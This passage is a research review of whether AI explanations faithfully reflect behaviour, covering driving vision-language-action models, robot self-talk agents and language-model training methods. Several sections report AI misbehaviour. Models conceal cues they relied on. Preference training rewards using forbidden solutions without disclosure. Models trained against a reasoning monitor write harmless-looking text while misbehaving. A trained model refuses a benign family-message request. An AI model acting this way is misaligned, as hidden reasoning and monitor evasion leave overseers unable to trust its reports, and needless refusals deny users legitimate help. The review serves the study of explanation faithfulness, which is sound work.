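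A match between the text and the trajectory is also weak evidence that the text affects the trajectory, since the image could produce both. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. In its hypothetical model, an observation leads to a scene description, then a justification, a decision and a trajectory, with each step depending only on the one before. A perfect judge would find all these steps consistent. But a model could also write a consistent chain while computing its trajectory by another route, so consistency is necessary for this kind of faithfulness but not sufficient.

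Foutter and colleagues also had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasoning on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned better trajectories even where its reasoning was the same or worse, so better trajectories are poor evidence of better reasoning.

### Deleting and replacing the text

As with R³, a change in the action after the text is deleted could be a reaction to the unfamiliar format. Even harmless rewording can shift a trajectory a little. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

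effect = D(edited text, original text) − D(paraphrase, original text)

D is the average distance between the trajectories the model produces from the two texts. The researchers tested four models and also measured how far each model's trajectory moves when its cameras are blanked. Both distances are in metres.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
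|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning has little effect. AutoVLA's trajectories matched its stated directions 93 per cent of the time on DriveLM, yet replacing its decision with one from another scene moved them only a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. With Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, but contradictory text moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. A researcher who had only deleted the text would have wrongly concluded that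 this model doesn't use it. The largest of these effects was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

Contradictory text can also change the action for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that ORION's stated changes of speed matched its driving better overall than those of two Alpamayo models. They then took a passage of reasoning that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty simulated road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

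Alpamayo-1.5, which had matched its text less well, changed its plans in the direction the text implied. On the empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.346 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.391 metres. Text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When the pedestrian text stayed in place during simulated driving, the car was 14.9 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper bounds, because the developers trained Alpamayo on real roads and the simulator's unfamiliar images probably weakened its vision.

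*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepThinkVLA, the robot policy that succeeded about as often with gibberish as with correct reasoning. When the policy received a corrupted instruction together with the reasoning it had written for the correct one, that reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the corruption. The text evidently can steer this robot, but it adds little when the instruction is already clear.

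### The reasoning-planning disconnect

The best-known evidence against driving explanations comes from *More Than Meets the Eye?* by Song, Huai and colleagues (2025). They used nuPlan, a large collection of real driving recordings, to build DriveMind, a question-answering dataset of about 50,000 samples from 61 types of driving situation. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from the images, a description of the scene and the path the human driver went on to take. Reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and sent only two back for rewriting.

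The dataset keeps images, reasoning, and motion and navigation data separate, so the researchers could leave any of them out. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and tested them on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how well the model steers a simulated car. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for plans covering three seconds.

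| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning, but no motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Reasoning, but no motion history or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Reasoning, but no motion or navigation data | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First version, with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |

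Leaving out the reasoning changed the open-loop score by 0.02 points, while leaving out the motion and navigation data lowered it by 38. A second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, also scored slightly better without images or reasoning than with both. Song and colleagues propose that models trained this way plan mainly from motion and navigation data, and that their reasoning is a by-product. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate plans and properly formatted reasoning, didn't raise the scores.

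The 38-point drop is less damning than it looks, because planning the next three seconds requires knowing the car's speed, which a still image doesn't show. The score of 92.9 for the model without images is more troubling, but it is also a problem for the test. If a model can score that high without seeing the road, most of the score must come from sensibly continuing the car's current motion, and reasoning about pedestrians or traffic lights can do little to improve it.

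Other experiments in the same study are harder to explain away. The researchers added a false sideways velocity, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v, to the motion data. A model that simply believed the false figure would move its endpoint by δ·v·T over a horizon of T seconds, so they calculated

ratio = actual shift of the endpoint / (δ·v·T)

A ratio near 0 would mean that the model corrected the error, perhaps from the images. With δ = 0.1, the average ratio was 2.17 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, so that model overreacted to the false data. The average was 1.35 for GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model that was not trained to drive.

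They also mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model trained by reinforcement learning still wrote correct reasons for turning left, but planned a turn to the right. This happened in every sample they inspected, so the text clearly did not determine the direction in these cases.

### Five contradictory reasons for one scene

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models understand the causes in a scene and whether they act on them. It classifies what is visible in a scene by its effect on the car. A green light that lets the car proceed is active. A pedestrian standing beside the crossing is dormant, because the car would have to stop if the pedestrian stepped out. A parked car well out of the way is a distractor. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such scenes and 1,000 reference trajectories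 for altered versions of them.

The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 45.8. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with error in the planned trajectory (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA, for example, had the smallest trajectory error, at 0.68 metres, but answered only 54.9 per cent of the questions correctly. Thirteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but doing well at one task clearly doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

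To test the effect of contradictory text, Chembu and colleagues used a scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. If the text controlled the trajectory, the five paths should have diverged. The researchers also hid the images, the motion history, or both.

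| Inputs left besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 | Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect | Unusable output |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect | Unusable output |

OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5 are driving models, and the other two are general-purpose. OpenREAD uses the text only when it has lost its images. Similarly, the text mattered in DeepThinkVLA once the usual source of information was unreliable.

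The result for Alpamayo-1.5 conflicts with the two studies in which contradictory text moved the model's trajectory. Chembu and colleagues used one scene and judged the spread of the paths by eye, so they could easily have missed an average shift of half a metre. That doesn't explain why orders to turn left and right had no visible effect even when the model had no other input. Perhaps text inserted this way didn't reach the part of the model that plans the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues tested 349 scenes with three random seeds, so their finding that the text has a real but modest influence is the better estimate for this model.

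### Looking inside the model

Replacing the explanation's text tests whether the words influence the action, but an explanation that has no influence, such as one written after the car has braked, may still give the correct cause. To check whether it does, researchers have to look at the internal activity that produces both the explanation and the action.

Song and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of its input. While the model was writing its trajectory, 27 per cent of the final layer's attention went to the motion and navigation data, 19 per cent to its reasoning and less than 2 per cent to the images. They take this as evidence of the disconnect, but 19 per cent is a substantial share. Attention also doesn't show whether different reasoning would have changed the model's plan.

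A stronger test changes the model's internal activity. A researcher could run the model on a scene with a pedestrian and again without one, then copy selected activity from the second run into the first, a technique called activation patching. If the model stops mentioning the pedestrian and also stops braking, its text and action depend on the same activity. If it stops mentioning the pedestrian but still brakes, they depend at least partly on different activity. Even when both change, the copied activity might encode something broader than the pedestrian, such as a busy street. These methods also take a lot of compute on large models and can disturb more than the researcher intended.

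### Braking for a pedestrian

Suppose a model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crossing, so I will brake" and plans to slow down. The plan could have at least three causes. The pedestrian may affect it through the text, or directly through the images, with the text having no effect. Or the car may have already been slowing, and the model is continuing that motion. The following edits distinguish these cases.

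| Edit | Pedestrian acts through the text | Pedestrian acts directly | Model continues earlier braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian and let the model write new text | No braking | No braking | Brakes |
| Replace the history of slowing with steady motion at the current speed | Brakes | Brakes | No braking |
| Keep the pedestrian, but change the text to "the crossing is clear" | No braking | Brakes | Brakes |
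| Remove the pedestrian, but keep the original text | Brakes | No braking | Brakes |
| Paraphrase the text | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |

The edit to the motion history must not change the current speed, because a slower car may not need to brake. Researchers can remove the pedestrian with image-editing software, and should erase the pedestrian's shadow too. Manalu and colleagues made this kind of edit, deleting objects that the models had named in their reasoning. The models' new reasoning never described the deleted object as present or relevant, but their new trajectories didn't always follow that reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

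Real models will often show a mixture, which can be measured. Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second. Without braking it covers 20 metres in two seconds, and if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared it covers

20 − ½ × 3 × 2² = 14 metres

Suppose removing the pedestrian raises the planned distance from 14 to 20 metres, while changing only the text raises it to 14.6. The text then accounts for 0.6 of the 6 metres, or 10 per cent of the pedestrian's effect. This would support the claim that the model brakes because of the pedestrian and refute the claim that it brakes mainly because of what it wrote.

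It could be best for a passenger if the car's stated reasoning has little effect on its driving, because a car that brakes for a visible pedestrian even when its reasoning says "the crossing is clear" is safer than one that acts on those words. But an engineer who trusts the reasoning may try to correct the car's behaviour by correcting the text, with little effect.

### Help in training and influence at test time

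These experiments mostly test a different claim from the ones in which robots improved after training on reasoning text, though the results seem to conflict. When contradictory text leaves a trajectory unchanged, that is evidence that the text doesn't cause the action, but not evidence about whether training on the text helped. Text that has no effect when the model drives may still have shaped its internal representations during training, just as an odd-one-out agent keeps what it learned after its explanation head is deleted.

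Foutter and colleagues draw a related distinction between functional reasoning, which improves performance, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In the study by Song and colleagues, only the comparison between versions trained with and without reasoning is relevant to whether training on reasoning helps. They found no benefit, though a model given no images did equally well on the same test.

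To test both claims, researchers could start from one pretrained model and train two copies on the same driving recordings. Copy A learns only to plan trajectories. Copy B also learns to write the reasoning, with reasoning dropout so that it can plan with or without text. They would then measure three things:

- Benefit of training = score of B without text − score of A
- Benefit of writing = score of B with its own text − score of B without text
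- Influence of meaning = shift in B's trajectory after contradictory text − shift after a paraphrase

If only the benefit of training is above zero, learning to explain has improved the model, but its explanations don't guide its driving. If the influence of meaning is large and neither benefit is above zero, the text controls how the car drives but doesn't improve it. A third copy of the model, trained on reasoning from the wrong scenes, would be the shuffled control.

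The test scenes should include cases that the motion history can't predict, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car moving at a steady speed. Researchers could also test which feature each copy relies on by training the copies on scenes where pedestrians always appear with a flashing sign and the reasoning mentions only the pedestrian, then testing them on scenes that contain one without the other. Chen and colleagues' results with simulated robots supply part of this comparison, since the policy with reasoning dropout did better than the standard one while writing no text. Giving that policy contradictory text would show whether it also follows what it reads.

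### The general case against trusting the text

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reasoning text alone is not enough to explain any language model's behaviour. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the text must include every critical cause. The fourth condition, sound logic, is less strict because a model may itself reason badly.

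Models often fail to meet the requirement that an explanation include every cause. In one cited experiment, researchers put a suggested answer into the question. Both models tested often used the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like an internal lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when asked how, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

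Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on this kind of reasoning. By this classification, 21.7 per cent of the papers built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the text reflects the model's real computation. Of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 did.

They accept that tests which edit the text have limits. The edited text may be unfamiliar input, and a model may have several routes to the same answer. For example, it can give 12 as the square root of 144 without the step "144 = 12 × 12", so deleting that step changes nothing. If an edit has no effect, the text was unnecessary in that case, but the model may still use it in others.

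Some defenders of reasoning text argue that the standard is too strict because people also rationalise. Barez and colleagues answer that in important matters people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's text without checking it. Others expect larger models and better training to close the gap, but Barez and colleagues find no clear evidence that larger models are more faithful rather than just more plausible.

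Defenders also point out that incomplete reasoning can still help with monitoring. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it even if the text leaves out much of the computation. The paper also supports continuing to monitor reasoning text, but it cites a study in which models trained to satisfy such a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving.

The main objection limiting their argument is that a model may need to use its text to solve hard problems. A model that can't solve a problem in one pass has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this for some complex tasks and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. Planning the next three seconds of a drive from the car's recent motion doesn't require written intermediate results, so the driving results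 are a poor guide to tasks where a model has to work out something it can't get from its other inputs.

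## Training explanations to be true of the agent's own behaviour

The teacher in the odd-one-out room wrote explanations about the task, so any agent that made the same choices would have received the same ones. If an agent picked the striped object because of its colour, the target explanation was still "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". To learn what influences a particular agent, an engineer needs targets derived from that agent's behaviour on altered inputs. The resulting explanation can describe the agent accurately and still be wrong about the world, like the one that named the lamp as the cause of the buzzer.

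### Messages that the agent has to act on

In Causal Self-Talk, a method from Roy and colleagues, an agent writes messages to itself and learns to act on them. They tested it in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Every outer room contains a duck with a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent starts each trial in the central room, receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and earns a reward if the first duck it bumps into has that tag. It can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Between trials there is a 10 per cent chance that the tags change places, so the agent has to remember where they were and notice when its memory is out of date.

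At each step t, a decoder turns the agent's memory m_t into a message z_t, such as "The gavagai is in the red room." The simulator supplies the true location as the training target. To let the message influence behaviour, one could simply feed it back in with the next observation x_{t+1}:

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)

This made almost no difference. The memory already contains whatever the message says, so the network can ignore the message. Causal Self-Talk therefore replaces the memory with an older one from the same episode, m_s, where s is earlier than t:

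m′_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_s)

The older memory doesn't include what the agent has since learned about the ducks, so the agent has to get this from the message. Roy and colleagues tried three training goals for an agent in this position:

- earn as much reward as possible from then on
- choose the actions that it would have chosen with its memory intact
- reconstruct the intact memory

In all their experiments, the older memory came from the very start of the episode, so the agent lost everything except the message.

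To test the result, Roy and colleagues injected a message that placed the requested tag in a random room, and recorded whether the agent went there next. Agents whose messages merely fed back into the network went there only slightly more often than chance. All three training goals made agents much more likely to follow the message when it was a coded list of all four tags' locations. The effect was weaker when the message was a sentence about one tag, where training for reward worked best, copying the intact agent's actions worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either disrupted learning or had no effect. Injecting true locations also helped agents find the right duck when the tags changed places before every trial.

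The injected messages worked only because the researchers wiped the agent's memory first. The test shows that the agent can act on a message, but in an ordinary run its memory might guide its actions while the message merely agrees with it. Wiping the memory also means the message has to include everything that matters for the agent's next actions. That is feasible with four ducks, but Roy and colleagues say it would be unrealistic in more complex environments. Their messages also describe where the agent believes things are, but not its goals or plans. In this task, an accurate message helps the agent earn reward, which may not be true in other tasks.

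### Current behaviour and out-of-date labels

Later research on language models often uses no message channel and instead compares what a model says with what it does on altered inputs. Guo and colleagues train a model to say how its answer would differ without a hint. If the original model answers A when the prompt includes "Hint: A", and B without the hint, the training label is "The response would change to B." After training, the researchers run the model on new questions, with and without hints, and write new labels that describe its current behaviour.

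The new labels are necessary because the training can change the model's answers. To limit this drift, Guo and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

L = −log p(label | prompt) + λ · KL(p₀(answer | input) ‖ p(answer | input))

Training averages both terms over many examples. Here p is the model being trained and p₀ is the original. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge.

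The penalty did not remove the drift entirely. With λ = 1, the main model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same pair of answers as the original on about 80 per cent of new questions. On the rest, the old label and the new one could differ. The model had trained only on labels that described the original, so one might expect it to go on describing the original. Its explanations usually matched its current behaviour instead:

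| Task | What the researchers removed | Explanation sided with current behaviour, where the labels differed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A hint naming an answer | 79% |
| Judging whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong | An instruction framing the post | 82% |
| Answering or refusing a request | A description of the user's role | 63% |

Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they trained without the penalty, the coupling disappeared, and the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

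The result is easier to understand given what the model would have to learn. With the penalty, its behaviour agreed with the old labels about 86 per cent of the time during training. A network that learns to report what it would do itself therefore gets most of the labels right, and it can already work out its own answers. To get the rest right, it would have to learn how an older version of itself differed. Without the penalty, agreement fell to about 54 per cent, so reporting its own behaviour would often have given the wrong label.

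To check whether the model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the trained model. The copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the trained model explaining itself. The ability came from the training, since the original model, with a few examples in its prompt, was right only 14 to 18 per cent of the time on the three tasks.

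#### Shared internal activity

If the model generates its explanations using the same process that produces its answers, changing its internal activity should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took pairs of questions that had the same hint but led to different answers and explanations, and copied activity from one to the other at one layer and word position at a time. Each time, they measured how much the answer and the explanation shifted. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model.

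The explanation also has to include the answer the model would give without the hint, and the evidence on this part is mixed. Guo and colleagues compared shifts in that answer with shifts in the explanation. They found a correlation when they copied from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't, but not when they copied in the other direction, and they cannot explain this.

#### How accurate the labels have to be

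In another experiment, Guo and colleagues rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70 per cent of the labels matched, the model's explanations followed its own behaviour. At 60 per cent or below, the explanations matched neither its current behaviour nor that of the original model.

The threshold of 0.7 is probably not a general rule. The researchers found it with a learning rate five times their usual one, because at the usual rate even very inaccurate labels did little harm. They also trained Qwen3-8B on labels that described a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' labels agreed on only 53 per cent of examples, and the accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The explanations still matched Qwen's own behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of Llama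 or the original Qwen. Llama's labels may do less harm than random errors because they describe a consistent model. Raising the learning rate also caused more drift but stronger coupling, the opposite of what the threshold would suggest.

Guo and colleagues used a narrow setting. They trained and tested each model on a single task, with one kind of cue chosen in advance, and always asked what would happen if that cue were removed. A model trained this way might not mention an influence that nobody asked about. The method also requires the model's behaviour to vary. In the refusal task, a user's role hardly ever caused the model to start refusing, so the model never learned to report this effect.

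### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer

Guo and colleagues' models explain themselves only when asked. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead work on the reasoning a model writes before every answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. They count the reasoning as faithful if this prediction is correct.

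When the reasoning fails this test, the first model rewrites it to say that the cue had an influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes faithful reasoning more likely and unfaithful reasoning less likely. Using rewritten examples was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. But the rewriting step accepts any text that leads to the right prediction, without checking whether the text describes how the model reached its answer.

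Hase and Potts score the simulator with

√(share of influenced answers it detects × share of uninfluenced answers it recognises)

A simulator that always predicted "no influence" would score zero, even if cues rarely mattered. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion parameters. For more general changes, such as asking which item is the least likely instead of the most likely, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement didn't carry over to cues against an answer, so the models had apparently learned to report a particular kind of influence. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they improved more.

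The method allows the model to keep following the professor. Hase and Potts say they take no position on which evidence a model should use. They also train on some of the model's own answers to the cue-free questions to keep those answers stable.

### Preference training and attractive explanations

Other kinds of training can make explanations less true. Developers commonly train language models on preferences, using a reward model that scores each response from its text alone and so can't detect whether the explanation is accurate. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied how this affects explanations in two tasks. In one, the prompt includes the solution to a mathematics problem and an instruction not to use it. In the other, the model chooses "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated occupation, and the prompt includes an instruction to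 avoid stereotypes.

In the mathematics task, the reward model gave high scores to correct answers, but lower ones if the response disclosed using the solution in the prompt. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to use the solution without disclosing it. When Ferreira and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Some of the extra accuracy could come from selecting better mathematics, since accuracy also rose when the prompt didn't contain the solution.

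They remedy this by giving the reward model the missing information. They run the language model again without the solution, or with "person" in place of the occupation. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the response saying that the language model used the forbidden information, and the reward model scores the response with that sentence included. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotyped one and the new answer isn't. For the mathematics problems, this requires knowing the right answer.

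The table gives the share of explanations that were unfaithful after training on preferences from the larger of two reward models. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the forbidden information was present, and didn't mention using it.

| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary preferences | 27.2% | 20.8% |
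| Admission added whenever the answer changes | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The admissions reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training, across both reward models and two ways of generating answers. Ordinary training was less consistent in its harm, and with the smaller reward model it slightly reduced unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task. The remedy requires someone to know which information the model shouldn't use and to be able to remove it from the prompt.

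### Reporting and steering

It is hard to get both true reports and better features by training on the same explanations. For example, if an agent in the odd-one-out room chooses by colour, a truthful label would be "I would choose differently if this object's colour changed." If training penalises changes in behaviour, the loss is lowest when the agent keeps choosing by colour and says so. Its reports improve, but it still fails wherever colour is the wrong feature. Without the penalty, training on the explanation might make the agent rely on colour even more, since practice at explaining a feature can strengthen its signal in the toy model with two shared units.

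The sentences that steered the odd-one-out agents did the reverse. At the start of training, a sentence saying that an object is correct because of its texture is false of an agent that chooses by colour. By the end, the agent usually chooses by texture, so the sentence is mostly true of it. But the agent could produce the same sentence if the steering had failed, so an engineer can't tell from the explanation whether the training worked.

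A developer could use the two kinds of training for different purposes. If the agent truthfully reports that colour influences it, the developer knows what to correct, and can then use different rewards, new training rooms or a teacher's sentences to correct it. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether one procedure can improve the behaviour and keep the reports true at the same time.

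### Changing the explanation, the behaviour or both

Pres and colleagues reward a language model when its explanation agrees with its behaviour. The model produces the two separately, so it can't adjust one after reading the other. Training can then improve the agreement from either side:

L = w · L_behaviour + (1 − w) · L_explanation

Training changes only the explanations to fit the behaviour when w = 0, only the behaviour to fit the explanations when w = 1, and both when w = 0.5.

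They first set w to 0 in a task where they could measure agreement exactly. Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce sequences of flips from 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of heads. For 50 of the coins it also learned to state that chance. For 40 of the others, it stated a probability p and received a reward based on a sequence of its own with h heads and t tails:

reward = (h · ln p + t · ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

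If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, it scores −0.61 for stating 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −1.19 for 0.2, so the most accurate report scores highest. No one has to tell it the true probability. Pres and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect reports, 0 for reports no better than always stating the average, and negative for worse ones. For these 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For the ten coins left out of this training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, close to the 0.62 for a model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other coins.

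Their other task was closer to ordinary use. The model stated a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests involving discrimination, and separately responded to a request of that type. Eight copies of the original model, each prompted with a different ethical outlook, judged whether the response followed the rule. A model could pass by saying that it refuses everything and then refusing everything, so Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests whenever they trained the behaviour.

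After the model was trained, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each rule and wrote new requests that the trained model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The table shows how often the model refused these requests, how often it refused harmless ones, and how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, succeeded. The paper gives two slightly different figures for the original model's refusals of harmless requests.

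| What changed in training | Refused when the rule said it would | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Explanations | 92% | Smaller fall than in the other two | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Changing only the explanations made the rules far more accurate, but in some responses the new rule left out a standard that a developer might have wanted the model to meet. When asked to look for signs that university applicants from minority backgrounds might not fit in, the original model stated a rule against promoting discrimination but agreed to read their statements. After explanation training it still agreed, but its stated rule covered only extreme cases, such as instructions for suicide or making explosives. The new rule more accurately describes what the model will refuse.

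When training changed only the behaviour, Gemini predicted the model's decisions on borderline requests slightly less well with the stated rule than without it. The original rules were vague, and training the model to satisfy them made it refuse more out of general caution, which Gemini could anticipate without reading any rule.

#### Evidence that one procedure can do both

Training the explanations and the behaviour together produced rules nearly as accurate as the best, and most of the safety improvement. This is the most direct evidence that one procedure can improve behaviour and make explanations more accurate, but it comes from a single training run on one model. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, predictability improved only slightly, because the model refused so few of the training requests that a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one.

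The judges were also unreliable. After training on both sides, the model refused a request to settle a family's disagreement about holiday plans and write a message declaring the matter closed. The published part of its rule forbids things like graphic descriptions of harm and sexual situations, and provides for neutral, informative responses to requests about human control of AI. This gives little reason to expect a refusal, but all eight judges found the refusal consistent with the rule, even though their instructions told them to reject rules that weren't relevant to the request. Gemini's predictions are therefore better evidence than the judges' scores that the explanations improved.

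Ferreira and colleagues' remedy also changed both the model's behaviour and its explanations, at least in the pronoun task. Compared with ordinary preference training, it reduced the effect of the occupation on the model's answers by 7 to 8 percentage points, and explanations that hid this effect became less common. The reward model now penalised responses that used the occupational stereotype, even if they didn't mention it, so training discouraged the model from using it. In the mathematics task, reliance on the forbidden solution fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

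Researchers can also combine explanation training with separate examples that change the model's behaviour but include no explanations. Guo and colleagues used, among other examples, invented questions about nonsense science, which the model could answer only by learning the answers they gave it. When asked how a hint affected its answers, the model was right 90.5 per cent of the time for these questions and 79.8 per cent for new nonsense questions. Its explanations also changed with its behaviour when the extra training used ordinary conversations, warmer replies, web text or direct refusals. But combining refusal explanations with web text lowered the model's score by about 5 points on a test of school mathematics and 7 on a test of truthfulness.

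This suggests that a developer could correct an agent's behaviour with rewards or new examples, and rely on its explanations to change accordingly. But the extra examples in these experiments taught new answers or a different manner, and the researchers did not test whether they led the model to use a causal feature instead of a shortcut. Researchers could test this in the odd-one-out room by training an agent that follows colour to report what influences it, then adding episodes in which only texture earns a reward. If the combination works, the agent should start choosing by texture in the deconfounded test. It should also start reporting texture as the influence on its choices, without being trained on new explanations.
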